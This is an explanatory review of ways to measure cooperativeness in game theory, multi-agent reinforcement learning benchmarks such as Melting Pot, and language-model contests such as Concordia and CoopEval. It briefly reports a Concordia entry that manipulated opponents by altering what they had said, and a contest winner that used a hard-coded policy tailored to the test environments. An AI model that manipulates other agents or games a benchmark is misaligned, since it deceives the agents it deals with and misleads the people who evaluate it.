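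An older measure uses a weaker condition. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. In the running example, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting, so the level is 2. The following formula converts α into a share of reward kept:

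$$s = \frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + N\alpha}$$

With two players and α = 2, s is 3/5, which matches the self-interest level. The two measures also agree in a public goods game, in which each of N players can contribute money that a central authority multiplies by c and shares equally. Apt and Schäfer give a selfishness level of (1 − c/N)/(c − 1), which converts to s = c/N. This is also the threshold for full cooperation in the corresponding example in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. A higher multiplier makes cooperation easier by this standard. The price of anarchy in this game is c, which rises with the multiplier because it measures how much the group loses when nobody contributes, not how hard it is to get selfish players to contribute.

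The measures differ when a game has more than one equilibrium. The selfishness level shows whether selfish players could remain in a good equilibrium once they had reached it, while the self-interest level shows whether they would leave a bad one. In the stag hunt, the selfishness level is 0 because two stag hunters have no reason to change. But a hunter whose partner hunts hare does better by hunting hare too, and sharing rewards doesn't help, because a lone stag hunter lowers the total from 4 to 2. This stag hunt has no self-interest level, because no exchange of rewards can make hunting stag the better choice whatever the partner does. If hares were scarce, so that a single hare hunter got 3 points but two got only 1 each, the self-interest level would be 2/3.

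The self-interest level also depends on which strategies represent cooperation. A researcher could have each agent choose either tit-for-tat or constant defection for a 100-round game. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, an agent does better with tit-for-tat even without an exchange. If its partner always defects, an agent playing tit-for-tat earns 99 and the partner earns 104, so after the exchange the agent has 104 − 5s, compared with 100 if it defects throughout. The level is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.6. As with the counterfactual measure, a longer horizon changes the result because it gives agents time to reciprocate.

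### Estimating the level by training

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates $s^*$ by training agents in games too complex to solve on paper. It uses three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games: Commons Harvest and Clean Up with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms with five. The researchers first built up each group one agent at a time, with every agent learning from its own rewards. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered $s$ in steps, continuing to train the same agents. The test is demanding because the agents start from selfish policies, so if they learn to cooperate at a given $s$, a selfish equilibrium probably no longer exists there.

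The table shows the group's average total reward at the end of training for values of s near the threshold, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

The estimate is the largest s whose average is not significantly worse than the best average under Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group. In Commons Harvest, s = 0.29 had the best average and s = 0.33 was clearly worse, so the level lies between these values. In Clean Up, s = 0.25 was best and s = 0.29 was worse with a p-value of 0.06. The paper uses a significance threshold of 0.1, so it places the level between 0.25 and 0.29. With the more common threshold of 0.05, s = 0.29 would not have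 counted as worse, and both games would have had the same estimate. Noisier results also tend to raise the estimate, because they make the test less likely to detect that a higher s is worse.

In recordings of one Clean Up run, three agents before the exchange cleaned at the start of each episode, left to eat when apples appeared, and returned only when the river had become so dirty that apples stopped growing. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It ate no apples but received part of the reward for each apple the others ate, which would be an eighth at s = 0.25.

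In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the group's total. When the researchers mixed cooperative and defecting policies, the total was highest with one defector, so the game didn't meet their definition of a social dilemma, which they had not expected from its design. The procedure can thus also show that an environment lacks the conflict of interests that researchers want to study.

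The estimates depend on how well the agents learn. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents with reward exchange together collected less than a single agent alone. With a fully shared reward, they would all have done better if one had used the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner.

The policies agents start with also affect whether they learn to cooperate. The researchers trained new groups from agents that had learned the game alone. These groups learned to cooperate even when they kept a slightly higher share than the estimated level, though more slowly. The higher share may allow both selfish and cooperative equilibria, and the starting policies may determine which one the agents reach. The paper recommends the lower, estimated level because it lets agents escape a selfish equilibrium.

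Each stage of training took 18 million steps. A seven-agent game needs seven stages to add the players and one for each of nine values of s, which comes to 288 million steps per run, or about 1.4 billion for five runs. The paper notes that more runs or longer training might have changed the results slightly. However, a benchmark would require this training only once for each environment, while the counterfactual measure requires a new selfish agent for each new group of co-players.

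### Comparing the difficulty of games

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* calls the self-interest level a metric for players' propensity to cooperate, and Apt and Schäfer call theirs a measure of willingness to cooperate. Both levels describe the incentives that a game gives to selfish players, so they are the same whether the agents playing it are altruistic or selfish.

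This makes the level useful for comparing results across tasks. If one training method produces full cooperation in a game with a level of 0.9 and another does so in a game with a level of 0.3 and the same number of agents, the second method has overcome a stronger incentive to defect. Comparing games with different numbers of agents is harder because the lowest possible level depends on the number of agents. The next table converts each known level into the weight an agent gives its own reward relative to that of any one other agent, and into how far the level lies between its lowest possible value and 1.

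| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Relative weight on own reward | Position between 1/N and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29–0.33 | 2.5–3 | 18–22% |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25–0.29 | 2–2.5 | 13–18% |

Lower values mean a harder game in each of the last three columns. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest of the three by the unconverted level, the hardest by relative weight, and about as hard as Commons Harvest by position. Researchers would have to agree on a scale before using the level to compare these games.

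The selfishness level uses another scale. In Apt and Schäfer's N-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives each of the others b, and the selfishness level is c/(b(N − 1) − c). If b is 2 and c is 1, the level falls from 1 with two players to 0.14 with five, which makes cooperation seem much easier in the larger group, although the equivalent share of reward kept is 2/3 in both cases. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, that share falls from 0.5 with four players to 0.2 with ten. Willis and colleagues also found that the effect of group size depends on how the agents influence one another. In some of their games, a suitable pattern of transfers keeps the dilemma from getting harder as the group grows, while in others the agents may have to share almost all of their rewards.

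A selfishness level can also be infinite, as it is in Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. Suppose two herders each choose how much of a pasture to use, and each unit of use is worth 1 minus their total use. Together they do best when each uses 0.25. If one uses 0.26, that herder gains 0.0024 and the pair's total falls by 0.0001, so the gain is 24 times the loss. If one uses 0.251, the gain is 249 times the loss. No finite α removes every such temptation, but a large α leaves only those that do almost no harm. The estimate for Commons Harvest avoids this problem because it accepts results that are statistically close to the best.

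Both levels measure incentives, which are only part of what makes a game difficult. Neither is meant to reflect, for example, how hard it is for agents in Clean Up to discover the value of cleaning. Both also add agents' rewards together, so they depend on the relative scale of those rewards. The basic self-interest level assumes that every agent keeps the same share, which suits symmetric games. For other games, Willis and colleagues define a general level that lets each agent transfer a different amount to each of the others, but the later paper leaves estimating it for Markov games to future work.

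Varying the incentives within one game avoids much of the difficulty of comparing scales. In a public goods game with four players, multipliers of 3.6, 2 and 1.2 give self-interest levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. A researcher could train agents with a new method in each version, without any exchange of rewards, and report the lowest level at which they still contribute everything. The result would describe the agents, because the versions would differ only in how strongly they rewarded defection.

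## Can cooperativeness be scored by performance across many tasks and partners?

The counterfactual measure requires a new selfish agent for every group of co-players. A simpler approach is to place an agent in many games with many kinds of partner and average its scores. If agents can gain by working together in all of these games, a high average might show a general ability to cooperate rather than just a habit that suits one task.

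### From intelligence to social intelligence

The approach comes from attempts to define machine intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition only success counts, so nobody has to decide which behaviour is intelligent.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, adapt the idea to groups. They point out that an environment generated at random will almost never call for social behaviour, so they add other agents to it. If μ is an environment, i a role in it and l a line-up of co-players, the social intelligence of agent π is:

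$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu) \sum_{i} w(i, \mu) \sum_{l} w(l)\, R_i(\mu, l, \pi)$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's average reward in role i with those co-players, and the weights w determine how much each environment, role and line-up counts.

Which agent scores highest can depend on the weights. The table applies the formula to the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, using total points and giving three kinds of partner equal weight.

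| Agent being scored | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 300 | 300 | 99 | 233 |
| Always defects | 500 | 104 | 100 | 235 |

The constant defector wins by a small margin. If half of the partners played tit-for-tat, and unconditional cooperators and constant defectors made up a quarter each, the tit-for-tat agent would win with 250 points and the defector would come last with 202. If half were unconditional cooperators instead, the defector would win with 301.

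Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their definition depends on these choices. They also describe a circular problem, since choosing suitable co-players requires knowing how socially intelligent they are.

Their definition is meant to measure performance, not willingness to cooperate. They hold that a very sociable agent that performs poorly is not socially intelligent. They define cooperative social intelligence as the ability to perform well where other agents share the same rewards, as in a team game, so an agent never has to sacrifice its own reward to cooperate.

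### How Melting Pot computes a score

Melting Pot applies this approach to learning agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) said they hoped it would become a standard benchmark. The first version had 21 substrates (environments and their rules, without the agents) and more than 85 test scenarios. Some substrates are purely competitive and others are team games, so the suite covers more than cooperation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a scoring procedure with five steps.

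1. A group of agents trains together in the substrate. In the published experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps.
2. The researchers separately train a background population of bots, which they use only for testing. They reward these bots for chosen events and sometimes combine several learned behaviours with simple code. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning.
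3. They combine the substrate with the background population to make a scenario. Some places go to the agents under test, called focal agents, and the rest to bots. The focal agents have never met these bots and can't learn during the test.
4. They average the returns of the m focal agents and leave out those of the bots:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{focal}} R^i$$

5. They rescale this average using the worst and best results that any agent achieved in the scenario:

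$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, which usually tests whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, which often tests whether a newcomer can recognise and follow the majority's conventions. In a third mode, universalisation, copies of the same agent fill every place. This exposes agents that rely on others to do a particular job. In one game about chemical reactions, a group did well in training and in most tests but poorly in this mode, because some of its members had specialised.

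The worst result usually came from an agent that moved at random, and the best from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly in the test scenario to maximise its own return. A score of 1 therefore often means that an agent did as well as a selfish specialist, not that it cooperated fully. In Clean Up and the open version of Commons Harvest, exploiters did not get the best results because they were too selfish. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that shared rewards with one another might set a better upper limit.

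The worst and best agents in the original comparison defined 0 and 1 on the scale, so only an agent tested later can score outside that range. If the worst agent in a scenario earned 50 points and the best earned 250, a new agent that earned 300 would score 1.25, and one that earned 30 would score −0.1. Neither score shows whether the agent cooperated, though a negative score may mean that an agent did worse than one moving at random. If the researcher recalculated the scale to include the agent with 300 points, the old best agent would fall from 1 to 0.8 even though its behaviour had not changed.

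### Doing well and doing good

The Melting Pot experiments tested whether agents trained to benefit the group score higher. They compared three kinds of learning agent trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" versions trained on the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial versions scored lower. In the suite's version of the stag hunt, two of the prosocial agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random in the tests, because they had met only cooperators in training and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

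Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' average return in scenarios where focal agents did not outnumber them. On average, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents, even though the main score ranked those agents lower overall. There were exceptions in the chemistry and cooking games, where prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners.

Another metric measured how evenly returns were spread among the bots. It uses the equality formula of Perolat and colleagues but first replaces every negative return with zero. This keeps the result within its normal range, but it treats a bot that loses 50 points the same as one that earns nothing. In a game based on Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs when both players defect, prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' average return and slightly increased inequality. The researchers think inequality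 rose because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to pair up with or exploit.

### Concordia and the share of cooperators

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a similar protocol for language-model agents, inspired by *Melting Pot*. In Concordia, a text-based simulator, agents write what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The paper appeared in December 2025 and reports on a contest held at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference.

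The protocol is meant to keep agents from benefiting by exploiting others. Its designers divide the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then choose the rules and co-players so that an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. An agent's score is the share of all agents present that play jointly cooperative strategies. The contest used five substrates.

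| Substrate | Situation | What agents have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt | Keeping cooperation going when defection may pay |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to visit, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Agreeing on a pub despite different tastes |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Reaching deals that both sides accept |
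| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day whether to strike for higher wages or work | Getting enough workers to give up a day's pay |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Making an agreement that their own villagers will support |

A score based on the share of agents that cooperate avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's. Tripling one merchant's payoffs would change the sum of all payoffs, but the designers could still classify the same deal as cooperative.

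But the designers have to make that classification separately for each scenario, which brings back the task-specific judgement that a general measure was supposed to remove. In the strike scenario, whether striking counts as cooperative depends on who is in the group. It is cooperative if the group consists of the workers, but the boss is also a character and has to pay the higher wages. In Haggling, a label that records only whether a merchant reached a deal would treat a hard bargain and a generous one alike.

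The share also depends on who else is present. Suppose one focal worker joins four others who always strike. If the focal worker strikes too, the score is 100%, but if it keeps working and benefits from the others' strike, the score is still 80%. To interpret either figure, a reader would need to know what a non-cooperative agent would score in the same scenario.

### What the contest measured

The contest ranked agents by their individual returns, not by this share, and a language model scored each agent's results. The organisers justified this by saying that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well as individuals. Yet they included some co-players that offered no opportunity to cooperate, and they acknowledge that agents could exploit irrational behaviour in the test scenarios. One contestant described an entry that manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what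 they had said.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Each team wrote code around the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better model. The agents then played in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

Raw scores from differently configured scenarios were not comparable, so the organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system that turns wins and losses against others into a number. The leading entry was rated 1,588, and a simple "rational agent" baseline was rated 1,477. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 111 points means that the stronger player would win about 65% of the time. The ratings don't measure how cooperative either agent is, and they could all stay the same even if every agent improved by the same amount.

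The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. The previously fourth-placed entry won, while the former leader had the lowest Elo rating of the six, below the baseline. Three other ranking methods, based on voting rules, agreed on the top three in this final but placed the former leader fourth. The methods agreed less about the first stage, where the eventual winner came fourth by Elo, joint second under one voting rule, eighth under another, and thirteenth under an experimental method that treats each run separately.

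The organisers also rescaled the raw scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in each scenario and 1 was the maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, though the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents did worse where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

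A score of 0.426 does not necessarily mean that agents achieved 43% of full cooperation. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the most an individual can earn is 500 points, by exploiting a cooperator throughout. If 0 points is scored as 0 and 500 points as 1, mutual cooperation scores only 0.6. If the maximum in a contest scenario also included gains from exploitation, an agent could cooperate perfectly and still score well below 1.

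The paper lists several limits. Participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that they had tailored their agents to the practice scenarios. The organisers tested only one language model, Gemma 2, which sometimes produced irrelevant text. The scenarios covered a small part of social life and used only text. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that Elo scores sometimes did not match their intuitive idea of cooperation. Gemma 2 was already a small model in 2024, so the results do not show how well current models cooperate.

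### Scores relative to a population

*CoopEval*, published in April 2026, argues that games that are not purely competitive have no independent standard of performance, and that researchers can only measure how an agent does relative to a population of co-players. It therefore pairs every model with every other and reports up to three metrics.

The first, called Mean, is a model's average payoff when all the tested models are equally common. The average in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above is this kind of score, so adding a copy of one strategy to the list of partners can change which agent ranks first.

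The second metric, fitness, is what a model would earn in the final population after 1,000 steps of change. All models start with equal shares, and those that earn more become more common. If the shares of the three strategies in the table changed gradually in this way, the unconditional cooperators would decline first. The defectors would then have fewer players to exploit and would die out. Tit-for-tat players would end up as nearly 80% of the population, and unconditional cooperators would make up the rest. Both would earn 300 points, while a returning defector would earn about 190. Fitness therefore gives the defector a lower score, but it can't distinguish the other two, because no defectors remain to exploit the unconditional cooperator.

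The third metric, deviation ratings, treats the choice of model as a game between users. In an equilibrium of this game, no user expects to gain by switching to one fixed model. The method finds the equilibrium in which users would lose the most by such a switch, then ranks models by how little a user would lose by switching to each one. Unlike with Mean, adding a copy of a model doesn't change the ranking. This is useful when two of the tested models are versions of the same system, as in *CoopEval*.

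The benchmark tests six language models in four social dilemmas, first unchanged and then with mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. These mechanisms let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that moves payoffs between players. The next table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

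| Mechanism | Equal shares of each model | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The newer models almost always defected without a mechanism. When there was one, selection for higher individual payoffs led to nearly full cooperation in every case the researchers could calculate. Reputation helped least, and it became less effective when the models had more information about the past. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

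Some individual models scored outside the range from 0 to 1. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning had a Mean of 1.14, so it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in these games, so other players must have earned less than their cooperative payoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56 with contracts, which the paper attributes partly to its sometimes being "overly nice". In the final population, where less capable models had become rare, Gemini's score fell to 1.00 and Claude's rose to 0.80.

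GPT-4o ranked last by payoff without a mechanism, with a Mean of −0.13. It was the only model that still cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games, and the others took advantage of it. GPT-5.2, which defected almost throughout, had the highest Mean, at 0.14.

### Skill and exploitation

These results support the objection that a high average payoff may reflect exploitation. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot and GPT-4o in *CoopEval* both helped their partners more than their rivals did, and scored lower for it. This is a problem only if the score is read as a measure of cooperativeness. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would accept it, since they set out to measure success among other agents.

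The Concordia designers try to solve the problem by building scenarios in which exploitation isn't rewarded. There is some evidence that this worked. When a language model rated the agents' logs for traits such as fairness and empathy, agents with higher ratings tended to earn more, although the model may have rated agents more highly because their negotiations had gone well.

However, if cooperation is always the best way to earn a high return, even a purely selfish agent has reason to cooperate. The score then measures an agent's ability to find and secure mutual gains, but not its willingness to give anything up for others. Two stag hunters, for example, would get full marks for performance but 0 on the counterfactual measure. In *CoopEval*, the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and the models most often justified their choices by their own interests. The high rates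 of cooperation under contracts show that the models understood the incentives.

Some of the skill may not be social. Reality Show and Haggling both require agents to calculate payoffs, so an agent that is bad at arithmetic could lose points even if it is willing to cooperate. All entries used the same language model, which removed one source of such differences, but the quality of the surrounding code still varied. Among the contestants who answered the survey, those who rated their programming skills higher tended to finish higher (correlation 0.81). A control task with the same calculations but no conflict of interest would help show how much of a low score comes from poor arithmetic.

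Exploitation is easier to detect, because a researcher can report the co-players' returns next to the agent's own, as Leibo and colleagues did. The co-players' returns alone would be misleading, since an agent that lets a defector take everything would score highest.

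## Is cooperativeness a stable trait that carries over between tasks?

Averaging an agent's results over many games gives every agent a number, even if the games have nothing in common. The number describes the agent only if its behaviour in some games helps to predict its behaviour in others. Its cooperation rate can still vary between games, since some games make cooperation harder for everyone. If three agents cooperate 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in an easy game and 40%, 20% and 0% in a hard one, each rate falls by 50 percentage points, but the correlation between the two games is 1. A correlation near 0 would mean that an agent's behaviour in the easy game didn't help to predict how it would compare with the others in the hard one.

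### People in economic games

Researchers have studied this question in people for longer than in machines. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported that people who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others. They called this general inclination to give something up to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype". Their participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the study used only games in which nobody could earn a good reputation by cooperating.

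Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The Norwegians came from a representative national panel and played for real money, which the researchers paid to a few participants drawn at random. In the dictator game, each person decided how much of 2,000 kroner to share with a stranger. In the public goods game, each decided how much of 1,000 kroner to put into a pool that the researchers then enlarged and divided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 800 kroner if both cooperated and 400 if both defected, while a lone defector received 1,200. In a second dictator game, participants could also reduce the payoff of whoever had kept the most.

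The table shows the correlations between these decisions in Norway.

| | Dictator game | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Second dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.22 | | | |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.05 | 0.13 | | |
| Second dictator game | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | |
| Punishment | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The correlations between the four measures of cooperation are all positive but weak, and all are statistically significant except the one between the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a correlation of 0.22, two decisions share about 5% of their variation. The correlation between the dictator game and the public goods game was stronger in an American sample (0.31), much as in the 2014 study, and weaker in Sweden (0.12) and Austria (0.13), where it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

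Weak correlations between single decisions don't rule out a useful score based on many of them. If k games have an average correlation of r with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a person's average over all k:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this average and an average over k further games of the same kind. The six correlations between the Norwegian measures of cooperation average about 0.17, so a score based on four such games would have a reliability of 0.45, and one based on twenty would have a reliability of 0.80. One Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a very poor measure of a person's cooperativeness, but a long series of games could be a good one, provided the added games were as closely related as these four.

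Even a reliable score would measure only what the games have in common, which may not be cooperativeness. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) address this doubt in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* In all the Norwegian games, people divided money with anonymous strangers in an online survey, so someone who thinks an even split is the proper answer might give it every time and behave differently elsewhere. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023) used a wider range of situations. The same people made ten decisions, each about a different aspect of cooperation, such as trust, coordination or the division of labour. They tended to behave consistently, and different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated.

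Reigstad and colleagues also tested whether behaviour lasted, by comparing two rounds of games about four months apart. Norwegians who had given nothing in either of two games in the first round cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second round. The rate was about 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given everything. Among the Americans in the 2014 study, the rate was 21% for those who had given nothing and much the same as in Norway for the other two groups. Early generosity therefore predicted later generosity, though many people must have changed groups.

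Their other evidence of stability is weaker than it looks. They scored each person as 1 minus the difference between the average decision in the first round and the average in the second, both on a scale from 0 to 1. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, their cutoff for high stability. But about 55% would have scored above 0.67 if everyone had picked a random number between 0 and 1 in each round. The share would be higher still if everyone gave roughly half each time, even though there would then be no lasting differences between people.

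Punishment was almost unrelated to cooperation, except in the second dictator game, where people may have shared more because they expected others to punish them. The samples for these comparisons were small (95 to 241 people), but the 2014 study found no relationship either. Zaps in games like Harvest are already hard to interpret within one game. If punishing and cooperating are also separate tendencies in people, adding them into one score would combine two things that don't predict each other.

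The human evidence might also fit a few types better than a single scale of cooperativeness. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, report that people in two-player games show a few consistent patterns of behaviour. Two people of different types could cooperate equally often on average and still respond to a new game in opposite ways.

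### Abilities inferred from a contest

None of this shows that learning agents have a similar trait. A trained agent may have learned one habit for the river in Clean-up and an unrelated one for the orchard in Harvest. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the results of a contest based on Melting Pot to look for abilities that agents carried from one game to another. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, usually for 80 episodes each.

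The organisers had labelled each scenario according to which of 16 cooperative demands it involved, such as following conventions, reciprocating or choosing partners. Tešić and colleagues reduced these to seven. Some demands, such as partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, always occurred together, so the researchers could not separate their effects. They also discarded demands that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were behaving well towards newcomers, playing as a visitor among a majority of strangers, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

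They then fitted a measurement layout, a statistical model that works backwards from scores and demands to an agent's abilities. Each entry has an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a base chance $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. If $\delta_{i,j}$ is 1 when test i includes demand j and 0 otherwise, the entry's expected score on test i is:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \left[(1-\delta_{i,j})\,\rho + \delta_{i,j}\,\theta_j\right]$$

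Because the terms are multiplied, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. An agent that is excellent at forgiving but very bad at following conventions will fail a scenario that needs both. The method estimates all the abilities together and gives each a range of plausible values.

The next table shows three of the paper's estimates. The last two columns apply the formula to imaginary scenarios with only one demand each.

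| Entry | Visiting | Conventions | Reciprocity | Base chance | Expected score, visiting only | Expected score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The ranking of the three entries reverses between scenarios that require visiting and those that require reciprocity. Their ranking by average score across all scenarios would therefore depend on how many of each kind the organisers included.

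Overall, the contest results showed no single ability behind the scores. Higher-scoring entries tended to be stronger in some respects, but several lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or response to time pressure, perhaps because few scenarios tested these.

The high scorers stood out for their high base chance. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the best entries did well mainly where cooperation was not required. They also report that, according to the contest's organisers, the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments. The designers of such a policy work out in advance what each environment rewards, so it can win without any general ability to cooperate. Several entries with learned policies had similarly high base chances too.

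The conclusion depends on which demands the researchers kept. After removing duplicates, they discarded six of the remaining 13 demands because those six did not lower scores. A scenario that required only some of those six therefore counts as requiring no cooperation, and success in it raises an entry's base chance. High scorers may have been good at kinds of cooperation that the model left out.

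The base chance is also easy to misread. The paper describes it as the chance of success when no demands are present, but the formula includes it as a factor once for each absent demand. Small differences in base chance therefore represent large differences in performance. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, an entry with a base chance of 0.85 has an expected score of 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, while an entry with a base chance of 0.76 has an expected score of about 0.15.

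To test the measurement layout's predictions, Tešić and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. They compared it with three standard prediction methods (linear regression, XGBoost and tabPFN) and with guessing the entry's average score. All four methods predicted better than the average for most entries. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layout. The layout was about as accurate as linear regression but also gave an interpretable profile. For several entries, none of the methods predicted well, and the researchers interpreted only the profiles of entries for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

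This check doesn't show that abilities carry over to new tasks. Each data point was an average over five episodes, so most entries had 16 points for every scenario. The researchers set aside 163 points for testing, which is not a multiple of 16, so they evidently split the data by point rather than by scenario. The model could therefore have been trained on other episodes of the same scenarios it was tested on. Setting aside whole scenarios, or better still whole environments, would test whether an ability estimated in some of them predicts behaviour in others.

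### From games to teamwork in language models

A more direct test compares behaviour in simple games with performance in a different kind of task. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports such a test on 41 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of each model, divided into two groups of five, first played six economic games.

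- In Weakest-Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The remainder triples and all the players share it, so each ends with 30 tokens if nobody takes any and 10 if everyone takes the maximum.
- A second version of the common-pool game lets players pay to fine members of their own group.
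- In Collective Risk, players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and must together contribute 100 over the whole game. If they fall short, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses all their savings.
- In O-Ring, players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve the quality of their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output.
- In the public goods game, players divide tokens between themselves, their group and a pool for everyone.

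The researchers then had the same models work as teams of scientific assistants. Four small teams took turns to analyse a dataset, build a model, evaluate it and write a report, while sharing one budget. The datasets were synthetic, so the correct findings were known. Another language model rated each report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how each game measure was related to the reports. Each figure is the change in a 0-to-1 score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure, holding the other games, general capability and working conditions constant.

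| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in Weakest-Link | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken from the common pool | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| More taken when fines are possible | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Larger contributions in Collective Risk | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| Larger withdrawals in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More given to the group in public goods | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

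The cooperative choice was not associated with better reports in every game, as it should be if all six games measured one trait that helped teams to work. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that put in more effort in Weakest-Link were slightly more accurate but less likely to finish. Only the O-Ring measure was associated with all three outcomes in the same direction.

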